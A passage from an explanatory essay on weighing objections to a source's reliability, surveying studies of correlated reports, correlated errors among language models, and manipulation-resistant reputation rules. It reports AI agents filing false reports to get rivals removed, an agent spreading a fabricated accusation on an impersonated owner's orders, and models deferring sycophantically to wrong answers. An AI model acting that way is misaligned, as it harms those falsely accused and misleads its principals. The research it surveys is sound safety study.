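This first experiment mostly tested how people react to a bad school. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a shared school links the experts only while its quality is unknown. Once the hearer knows whether the school is good or bad, they can learn no more about one expert's reliability from another's. A second experiment, also with 100 people, was a better test of dependence because participants learned only whether the experts had attended the same school, not how good any school was. The researchers report that people revised their beliefs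 appropriately there as well.

The earlier *Reasoning about dissent* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2019) used the same two scenarios, but the third expert contradicted the other two. When a lone biologist denied that the salmon would increase, participants rated that biologist's reliability at 0.49, compared with about 0.71 for each of the others. When a lone economist denied that the market would crash, participants lowered their reliability ratings for all three economists about equally. The paper's results section reports that the lone biologist clearly reduced belief that the salmon would increase, but its discussion section reports no reduction.

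When a toxicologist objects to a site that other experts have endorsed, how much the endorsements should offset the objection depends on whether they are independent. With the usual rates, two independent endorsements and one objection raise trust from 0.80 to 0.84. If the second endorsement copies the first, trust instead falls to 0.73.

Other research is less encouraging about people's ability to allow for such links. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) studied *correlation neglect*, the tendency to treat linked pieces of evidence as if they were independent. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes a failure to distinguish a true consensus from a false one, in which the agreeing reports all go back to one source. These findings are compatible with Madsen's. In Madsen's study, the participants who learned about the shared school read about it in a separate message after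 the reports, and the researchers tested only whether beliefs moved in the right direction. People may respond to a link when someone points it out, but still discount for it too little or overlook links they have to find themselves.

### How language models count linked reports

Shao and colleagues measured how well language models weigh correlated reports when told the exact correlation. Each question had a hidden yes-or-no answer with a stated prior probability. Two independent sources each issued three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the correctness of one report correlated with that of another from the same source. The prompt gave every number needed to calculate the correct probability.

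Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if there is no dependence between them, and only one if they are fully dependent. Their combined value falls quickly as dependence rises, because the second report adds much less than the first and the third adds even less. At a dependence of 0.3, for example, the second adds 0.53 of a report and the third adds 0.18.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once, here by using only the earliest report from each. The table compares this rule with counting every report in full. The error is the average squared distance from the correct probability, which is also the amount each rule adds to the expected Brier score.

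| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Error from counting every report | Error from counting each source once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.030 | 0 |

Counting each source once is right only when the later reports are pure copies. At a dependence of 0.3, it does more harm than ignoring the dependence. Part of the harm comes from always choosing the earliest report. A rule that instead gives each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports, has less than half the error when there is no dependence.

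Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 of these questions to four commercial models. Without any instruction on how to count sources, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability on all but one or two questions. When told to count each source once, they followed the instruction just as precisely, but their answers became less accurate. On questions with no dependence, the instruction raised their expected Brier score by 0.044. A perfect answer would still have an expected score of 0.133.

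Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted dependent reports, treating three fully dependent ones as worth 2.9 independent ones. The instruction therefore reduced its error by 0.030 when the reports were fully dependent, but increased it by 0.030 when they were independent, because the model then discarded useful reports.

GPT-6 Luna tended to repeat the prior probability and make little use of the reports. The instruction reduced its error by 0.014 when there was no dependence, even though the model rarely gave the answer that the rule required. At other levels of dependence, the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero. The instruction also reduced error for two open-weight models in some conditions, including by 0.078 for Qwen2.5 32B at full dependence.

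The fact that a model follows the instruction is therefore no evidence that the instruction helps. Whether it helps depends on how the model was counting before. Opus and Sol used a low level of reasoning in these tests, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off, which may explain some of the difference between the two pairs.

A gentler note was safer. It said that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the models should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It did no noticeable harm to any of the four models, but it helped less than the stricter instruction in the cases where the stricter instruction worked best.

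These results depended on the models knowing the numbers. In a follow-up on 998 questions, the researchers described the dependence only in words. Opus then matched the full-information answer on 319 questions and Sol on 435, whereas both had matched it on all 998 when they had the numbers. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody could calculate that answer from the words alone. But the version without numbers is closer to an assistant's usual position, because a toxicologist who writes in about a health site is unlikely to say how correlated their opinion is with the previous expert's.

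Weaker models can treat copies of a report as confirmation when nobody tells them that the reports are copies. Metales and colleagues asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, so the models had almost no evidence except the reports they were given. With one report of a false claim, the 14-billion-parameter model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims. With three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted 90%, and a note that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of claims with three identical reports and none when the note was added. When the three reports were worded differently, it accepted all of the claims, and it still accepted 36% when a note explained that the reports were rewrites of one story. These models are well behind the current best, but the result suggests that a paraphrased objection is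 harder for a model to discount than one copied word for word, even when the model is told that it is a paraphrase.

Repetition can also override a model's preference for credible sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or organisation, with each of the two facts attributed to a different source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when the prompt showed one social media user's version twice and the government's version once, every model favoured the repeated version. The repetition moved the models' answers by about 30 percentage points on average, nearly as much as adding a second social media user who agreed (34 points). When the prompt named both users but gave their version only once,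 the shift was 6 points. So the models were responding mainly to the repeated text, not to the number of people who supported it.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning a small model to answer the same way with or without repetition, and adding a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79%. The experiment used conflicting facts instead of objections, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. If the result carries over, an anonymous user could outweigh a regulator's assessment of the health site by getting the same complaint into the assistant's search results twice. Removing duplicate text before the model reads it would prevent the simplest version of this.

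### When the challengers are AI models

An assistant could ask several AI models to review the health site instead of waiting for toxicologists. These models can make the same mistakes without copying one another, because they learned from much of the same text by similar methods.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% if they had been independent.

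If nine AI challengers with the toxicologist's rates all objected to the site, treating their objections as independent would lower trust from 0.80 to 0.0002. Using an effective number of 2.18 independent objections would lower it to 0.27.

Sentence pairs like these are often ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. Ambiguity can't fully explain them, though, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent judges on such tasks. That comparison favours people, because the same group's majority view defined the right answer, so the majority could never be wrong.

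Newer models show similar correlations. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found average correlations of 0.46 on a mixture of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The paper also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model fails at once, as the example of the competing websites illustrated. A group of 67 models all missed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a few of them may reflect mistakes in the answer key rather than failures by the models.

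When AI models get the same question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. Using better AI challengers should therefore make each objection more informative, but a second or third objection may add less than expected.

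The measured benefit of choosing models from different developers is small. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used classifiers that read models' internal activity to study how often two models both accept the same false claim. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the rate of shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared mistakes rose slightly.

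The arithmetic explains why. If two reviewers each accept a fraction p of false claims, they both accept the same one with probability

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each err with probability p = 0.20 and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, both err 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving p to 0.10 and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. An assistant choosing a second AI reviewer should therefore usually care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

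Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. An assistant could similarly ask its AI challengers, in separate questions, whether the site is reliable and whether it is unreliable. The test would miss a wrong verdict that both challengers give consistently, so passing it wouldn't show that they are independent.

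The assistant is a language model too, and may share its challengers' blind spots. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models suggested answers to problems in arithmetic, logic and several sciences. The models accepted a wrong answer more readily if they were already inclined to give it. Such answers also lowered accuracy more than random wrong suggestions made equally often. An assistant is therefore most likely to accept a false alarm from a model that misreads the site in the same way as the assistant does. If the assistant then finds the objection convincing, its agreement partly repeats the challenger's mistake and should not count as a second opinion.

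## What if the challenger gains from discrediting the source?

The toxicologist's rates of 60% and 20% come from a period when objections had no commercial effect. If the assistant starts sending readers elsewhere whenever somebody objects to a site, that site's competitors gain from objections.

Suppose competitors now object to a quarter of all sites, regardless of reliability, and the assistant can't tell their objections from sincere ones. The share of reliable sites that draw an objection rises from 20% to 40%, and the share of unreliable ones from 60% to 70%. Out of 100 sites, 32 reliable ones and 14 unreliable ones now draw an objection, so trust after an objection should be about 0.70. An assistant that still used the old rates would lower it to 0.57. Competitors may also prefer to attack reliable sites because those sites take their readers. If they object to half of the reliable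 sites and none of the unreliable ones, 60% of each kind draw an objection, so an objection is no longer evidence about a site's reliability.

The assistant can re-estimate the rates, but competitors can respond to that too. Suppose it recommends only sites it trusts at 0.75 or more. Competitors who attack good and bad sites alike gain by objecting more often until they object to half of all sites. At that point the correct trust after an objection is 0.75, so an objection no longer keeps the assistant from recommending a site, even when it is a sincere one from the toxicologist. Re-estimating therefore protects the sources, but the assistant loses the benefit of what honest critics know unless it can tell the challengers apart.

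### A rule that removed anyone who was reported

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem in groups of AI agents that could report one another for breaking rules. They used three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- In social media marketing, each agent advertised a product, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite post.
- In the chatbot competition, pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer.
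- In fishing, agents shared a lake of 3,000 fish that regrew over time, and overfishing could destroy the stock for everyone.

Each environment had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. An agent that the system removed earned nothing from then on.

Half the agents were badly behaved. Ye and Steinhardt made some of these by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They prompted the others in one of three ways. The mildest prompt told the agent to win at all costs, the next hinted that it could use the enforcement system to get rid of competitors, and the most explicit told it to do so by filing reports. Four kinds of bad agent in three environments made 12 settings. A separate language model judged afterwards which agents had actually broken a rule. Its verdicts matched those of a more capable judge for 81–89%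 of agents, and it missed violations more often than it found ones that hadn't occurred.

Under the first rule, a single report was enough to remove an agent. This failed in social media marketing and the chatbot competition when the bad agents were fine-tuned, because they filed so many false reports that rule-abiding agents were removed nearly as fast as rule-breakers. One marketer wrote in its reasoning that it would report a competitor because the competitor's post about a speaker might be taking its customers. Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports, and a second model fine-tuned on the same data behaved the same way.

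In fishing, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that they did this out of self-interest too. A marketer gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, but a fisher gains most from the removal of those who take too many fish. Among the prompted agents, by contrast, even those told only to win filed so many false reports in fishing that most agents were gone within three rounds.

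So it matters what exactly a challenger stands to gain. A competing health site is like the marketer, because it benefits if the assistant drops any rival. A clinic that relies on the source's data is more like the fisher, because it gains from exposing real errors and loses from discrediting good information.

### Checking reports and scoring reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other rules. In one, a small language model checked every report by reading the accused agent's last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason. The system removed the accused only if the checker found a clear violation. A bad agent could still file another false report in the next round without penalty, and the amount of checking grew with the number of reports.

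Another rule removed the reporter whenever the check failed to support the report. That discourages false reports, but it penalizes honest mistakes as heavily as lies. A reporter who is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of being removed within ten reports.

A gentler rule gave each reporter a reputation, calculated as the average of a Beta distribution:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker upheld, and f is the number it rejected. A new agent's reputation starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the system runs a check only when that score reaches 2/3. So a newcomer can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same target.

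A weakness of this rule is that an agent can make up for false reports with true ones. If the checker has upheld six of an agent's reports and rejected two, the agent's reputation is 8/11, or 0.73, which is higher than a newcomer's.

The last rule made each further false report count more heavily. The first counts as three rejected reports, the second as six and the third as nine. The same agent's two false reports now count as nine rejected reports, so its reputation is (2 + 6)/(3 + 6 + 9), or 0.44, and it can no longer trigger a check by itself. It would need 18 upheld reports to offset the two false ones, compared with four under the ordinary formula. An agent that files 300 reports could include only nine false ones without its reputation ever falling below 2/3, whereas the ordinary formula would allow 100.

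### The comparison across 12 settings

The scores below compare how quickly each rule removed rule-breakers with how quickly it removed everyone else. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Environment and type of bad agent | One report removes | Check first | Remove failed reporters | Reputation | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
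| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
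| Chatbot, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Escalating penalties came first in four of the 12 settings, second in seven and third in one. In eight of the 12, they also needed less checking than the rule that checked every report. Ye and Steinhardt recommend them to a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

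Removing failed reporters won more settings, five in all. In each of these, the prompt had steered the bad agents towards removing competitors, so they filed many false reports and the rule caught them quickly. But the same rule did worse than chance against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot competition. Simple checking won two of the three settings in which the prompt only told agents to win. The ordinary reputation formula won easily in fishing with fine-tuned agents, perhaps because most reports there were accurate and heavier penalties mainly weakened useful reporters.

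Small gaps in the table mean little, because the score for escalating penalties rose from 2.76 to 3.40 when Ye and Steinhardt repeated one social media setting with four runs instead of eight.

The simulations also divided agents into good and bad and used removal as the only punishment. No agent tried to fool the checker, though a more skilled attacker probably would. The biggest difference for the assistant is that the checker could find a violation in the accused agent's recent posts, answers or catches. Finding out whether a health site is reliable may take months, and a challenger's reputation can't change until then.

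### Limiting what one challenger can do

An older idea from research on recommendations is to limit challengers' influence to the credit they have earned. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, track how much each person's rating changed a prediction and whether the change reduced the error. A person's next rating can do no more harm than the total good their earlier ratings did, plus a small starting allowance.

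The toxicologist's objection to the health site would normally lower trust from 0.80 to 0.57. If the site is reliable, that raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.18, a harm of 0.14. A new challenger with an allowance of 0.02 isn't permitted to do that much harm, so their objection lowers trust only to 0.76. If the site proves unreliable, the challenger earns a credit of 0.07, and their objection to a second site like it can lower trust to 0.64. If that objection is also right, their third has its full effect.

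A false objection uses up credit, so no single identity can do more net harm than its starting allowance. People who want influence also do best by rating honestly. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* similarly proposes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. With such limits, nobody needs to work out a challenger's motives.

With this protection, the assistant partly ignores even honest newcomers' first objections. Resnick and Sami prove that any method with such a guarantee must discard some information from honest raters, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed person from a lucky guesser. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, a fully protected system has to ignore everyone. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by capping the combined influence of agents that run on the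 same model, which works only if the system can identify those agents.

A challenger can also earn trust on easy cases and then use it in a valuable one. A competitor might correctly flag twenty obvious scams and then attack its main rival. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied a similar attack on systems that assign tasks to agents. When a system used an agent's record in one skill to estimate its ability in a related one, an attacker with a perfect record in an easy skill could win tasks it had never attempted. Requiring some direct record in the new skill before counting the related one limited the attack but did not end it. In the simulated markets of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), every seller planned to exploit its reputation at the end, when it had no future sales to lose.

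The assistant should keep a separate record of objections from which the challenger stood to gain. Suppose a challenger flags 60% of unreliable sites and 20% of reliable ones when it has nothing at stake, but 60% of unreliable direct rivals and 55% of reliable ones. Its objection to a direct rival should lower the assistant's trust in that rival only from 0.80 to 0.79.

Another defence is to count only the complaints beyond the number an honest source would normally attract. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which satisfied buyers sometimes complained by mistake. Their rule penalised sellers only for complaints above the usual rate of such mistakes plus a margin. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 89–96% under the five other penalties tested. This helps with accidental complaints, but a competitor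 could file enough false ones to push an honest source over the limit.

The assistant's own experience of the source is harder for a competitor to fake. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, put two colluding agents into simulated communities where members shared gossip about who had helped whom. The two helped no one, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models tested, the other agents still ended up better off than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. The assistant could similarly check some of the health site's answers against independent references.

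### Accusations that somebody else passes on

A motive is harder to spot when the accusation arrives through a third party. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents that had email accounts and long-term memory. In one test, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner, gave the agent a fabricated accusation against a person and told it to spread the accusation widely. The agent emailed everyone on its mailing list and tried to post the accusation on a social network for AI agents.

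The agent that sent that email had nothing to gain, but it hadn't investigated the claim, so even a good track record wouldn't have made its message more credible. When an agent forwards an objection, the assistant should ask who first made it and use that person's hit and false-alarm rates. If nobody knows, the assistant should treat the objection as coming from an unknown challenger.

This was a single staged case, so we can't infer from it how often agents spread false accusations. Shapira and colleagues also saw one agent warn another, unprompted, that a researcher's requests looked like attempted manipulation. The second agent had been complying with the requests and became more careful. A system that blocked all second-hand warnings would have blocked this one too.

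### Honest critics and interested ones

Penalties for failed objections may deter honest critics more than dishonest ones, because honest critics usually have less to gain. Suppose the toxicologist gains 1 point from a successful objection, a competitor gains 10, and either loses 5 from a failed one. To gain on average, the toxicologist must be more than about 83% sure of success, while the competitor need only be more than about 33% sure. Ye and Steinhardt measured how often their rules removed rule-abiding agents, not how many honest warnings a penalty would prevent.

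The penalty might make the toxicologist miss more unreliable sites while barely changing the assistant's expected Brier score. Suppose it leads the toxicologist to flag only the clearest cases, which are 30% of unreliable sites and 5% of reliable ones. The toxicologist then catches 6 of the 20 unreliable sites instead of 12, but the score only goes from 0.140 to 0.142 because the remaining objections are stronger evidence. If the missed sites give dangerous advice, the Brier score is a poor measure of the loss.

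Reputation formulas can also undervalue a good critic. With 12 correct objections out of 28, the toxicologist would have a reputation of 0.45 under the ordinary formula and 0.03 under the one with escalating penalties. A score of 0.03 amounts to being ignored, even though the objections are informative. The formulas count only how many accusations succeed, so they give low scores to anyone who examines sites that are mostly good. Escalating penalties also depend on the number of errors rather than the rate, so a critic who is right 90% of the time would have a reputation of 0.73 after ten reports but 0.36 after a hundred. An assistant that uses such a score to discourage abuse shouldn't also use it to estimate how likely the critic is to be right.

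It may be better to ask challengers how confident they are and score their answers. A toxicologist who correctly believes there is a 43% chance that a site is unreliable gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 43% rather than claiming certainty. A competitor with enough money at stake might still exaggerate and accept a bad score.

Treating every suspicious warning as an attack is also risky. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they never seriously considered that it might be true. They checked it by asking the account that the impostor had supposedly taken over, and a real impostor would have given the same reassuring answer.

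People with an interest in discrediting a source may also know the most about it. A chemist at a competing company might flag 90% of unreliable additive sites and 40% of reliable ones, while a disinterested generalist flags 20% of unreliable sites and 15% of reliable ones. The chemist's objection should lower trust from 0.80 to 0.64, and the generalist's only to 0.75. The chemist's motive is a good reason to ask for evidence that the assistant can check. If the chemist examines the site and raises no objection, despite having the knowledge and motive to do so, trust should rise from 0.80 to 0.96.

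## Do current AI systems use reliability information well?

The calculations so far describe an assistant that weighs a source's claims by the source's reliability, then corrects the conclusions it had drawn from them. Current models can make mistakes at either step.

No experiment seems to have reproduced the toxicologist's case yet, in which a third party tells a model that a source it relies on is unreliable, so the evidence is indirect. In the closest experiments, gossip simulations by Zhu and colleagues, agents running on most of the models tested discounted false criticism of other agents. But those agents had their own experience of the others, whereas our assistant has never checked the health site. Most other experiments give a model a source's name or accuracy and measure how much the source's claims change the model's answers. Many of the models in these experiments are small or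 several generations old, and the strongest current ones may behave differently.

### Reliable news sites and popular ones

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the models that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability, and the reliability scores combined existing ratings. A model that used reliability well would move its answer further towards a figure from a reliable site than towards the same figure from an unreliable one.

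The 13 models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (the last three also in smaller "mini" versions), Mixtral 8x7B, and Qwen2.5 in two sizes. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between the size of a model's change and the site's reliability was 0.03. Popularity mattered slightly more, with a correlation of 0.07, but neither mattered much.

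These correlations could mislead on their own because the answers were in very different units, so a model could weigh sources perfectly and still show a weak overall correlation. The researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and figure, which avoids this problem. The more reliable site produced the larger change in only 51–52% of these pairs, where chance is 50%.

Larger and newer models were better at a related skill, changing their answers more when a figure was closer to the truth than their first answer. On this measure, where 0 is chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.04 and GPT-5 scored 0.22. GPT-5 also kept correct answers most often, 92% of the time. Yet its correlation with source reliability was 0.03, no better than average. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model notice an implausible claim, but that judging a news site requires knowledge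 of that site.

A model could fail this test because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them correctly but doesn't use that judgment. To separate these explanations, the researchers had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' actual scores, so the models had some idea of which sites were reliable. The size of their changes correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.089 with the actual scores. Both explanations therefore seem partly true.

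The 0.46 correlation may also exaggerate how much the models used their ratings. The models had probably already seen the figure when they rated the site, and a model that finds a figure implausible might both rate the site low and leave its answer unchanged. If the ratings reflected only the site, the correlation between the changes in the models' answers and the sites' actual scores should have been roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, about twice what the researchers observed. This comparison is rough because the researchers calculated the 0.41 per site and the other correlations per trial.

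Asking for a rating first helped a little (0.089, compared with 0.03 overall). Telling the models to weigh new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability, as a Bayesian would, also made them more sensitive to reliability, but it made them change their answers too much and abandon more correct ones. Telling them to check first whether their original answer was right helped them keep correct answers. For GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, adding that a web search had confirmed the site's statement made little difference, so doubt about whether the site had said it doesn't explain the result.

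Schuster and colleagues found a similar gap between judgment and behaviour in 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They asked each model which of two sources was more credible and compared its answers with how it had resolved conflicts between such sources. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference had the same direction as its behaviour but was stronger. In 38, the stated preference was the opposite of the behaviour. All 13 models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

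A model may also act on a message it has just rated as untrustworthy. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested models including LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct by having them rate a message's credibility, then giving them a user's request and simulated tools for carrying it out. The models acted more often on messages they had rated as credible, but low ratings did not reliably prevent them from acting. Without the rating step, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average. So it may help to have an assistant state how much it trusts the health site before using it, even though the statement does not reliably predict what the assistant will do next.

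### When the prompt states a source's accuracy

If the prompt gives a source's accuracy as a number, the model doesn't have to judge the source, so any remaining error comes from how it uses the number. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* tested how two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, use such a number. Each question had four options, and a hint in the prompt stated a predictor's accuracy and which option it had chosen. The researchers sampled each model's answers hundreds of times with and without the hint to measure how much the hint changed the odds of the model choosing that option.

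Bayes' rule gives the correct change. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If an option is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If it is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r)/3. The log-odds of the named option should therefore change by

log(3r / (1 − r))

The log-odds should be −1.85 at a stated accuracy of 5%, 0 at 25% (chance), and 4.04 at 95%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore raise the log-odds by 5.89, but the researchers found that it raised them by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. The odds should have become about 360 times higher, but they became 4.3 times higher in Qwen and 1.5 times higher in Gemma.

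Both models also moved towards the named option when the predictor was right 25% of the time, and even when it was never right, even though a predictor that is never right rules out whatever it names. When the prompt was more direct, with a professor saying that an option was wrong, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

In both models, the hint had an effect of 0.44 units when it was attributed to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, compared with at least 2 units when it was attributed to the user's dog. The researchers also placed hints in a mock web page, with or without a warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the effect by about 1 to 2 units but left it well above zero.

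The result about warnings is the closest of these to the toxicologist's objection, and it is less worrying than it sounds. Suppose the health site answers a question with four options, and that an unreliable site would pick one at random. With trust of 0.80, the site should be right 85% of the time, so its answer should add 2.83 to the log-odds of the option it names. After the objection, trust falls to 0.57, the site should be right 68% of the time, and its answer should add 1.85. The objection should therefore reduce the site's influence by about 1 unit, leaving most of it in place. A warning should remove all of a source's influence only if the model has reason to believe the warning completely. The responses to malicious and never-correct sources are clearer mistakes, because there the prompt presents the source's unreliability as a fact.

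Training that rewards agreement is one possible cause. The researchers trained a small model on an artificial task with an informative source and a useless one, and rewarded it equally for following either. Afterwards, the model followed both, though it followed the useless source less strongly. This shows that such training can produce the problem, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma.

### Why some models respond more than others

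Larger models respond to stated accuracy very unevenly. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told four models that a source had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The table shows how often each model switched to that option after answering correctly without the hint.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
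| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma and Qwen are almost the same size, so size can't explain why Gemma responded strongly to the stated accuracy and Qwen didn't respond at all. The models had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could. Some of the models might have used the stated accuracy better if they had been able to reason before answering.

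Switching was sometimes reasonable, even though it always produced a wrong answer. Without a hint, GPT-5.4 answered 46% of the questions correctly. A model that is right less than half the time should usually defer to a source that is right 90% of the time, unless it can tell which of its own answers are likely to be correct. GPT-5.4's apparent robustness may therefore be partly a failure to use good information.

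In all four models, the word "expert" changed more answers than a stated accuracy of 90%, and the gap was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6. With these models, a challenger's title might count for more than an excellent track record.

Newer models also respond to stated accuracy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on questions the models had answered correctly. The prompt attributed a plausible wrong answer to a source and gave the source's past accuracy. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's.

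In another test, the suggested answer was correct for half of the questions. Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Neither pattern seems right, because Opus 5 ignored many good corrections, while Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything a credible source said, including wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly before.

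Prompts that told the models not to give in to the user also made them less willing to accept corrections from credible sources. A developer who uses such a prompt to make an assistant firmer with users could therefore also make it less responsive to a toxicologist with good evidence.

Recent models also tend to give hearsay less weight than stated facts. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models new information about everyday situations, introduced either as something they had learned or with the words "Someone said that". The hearsay version moved their probabilities less in 13 of 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The difference was a modest 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points, while new information moved the probabilities by 16 to 29 points on average. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Jhang's data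 specify which way each probability should move but not how far, so the experiment can't show whether the models reduced the weight of hearsay by the right amount.

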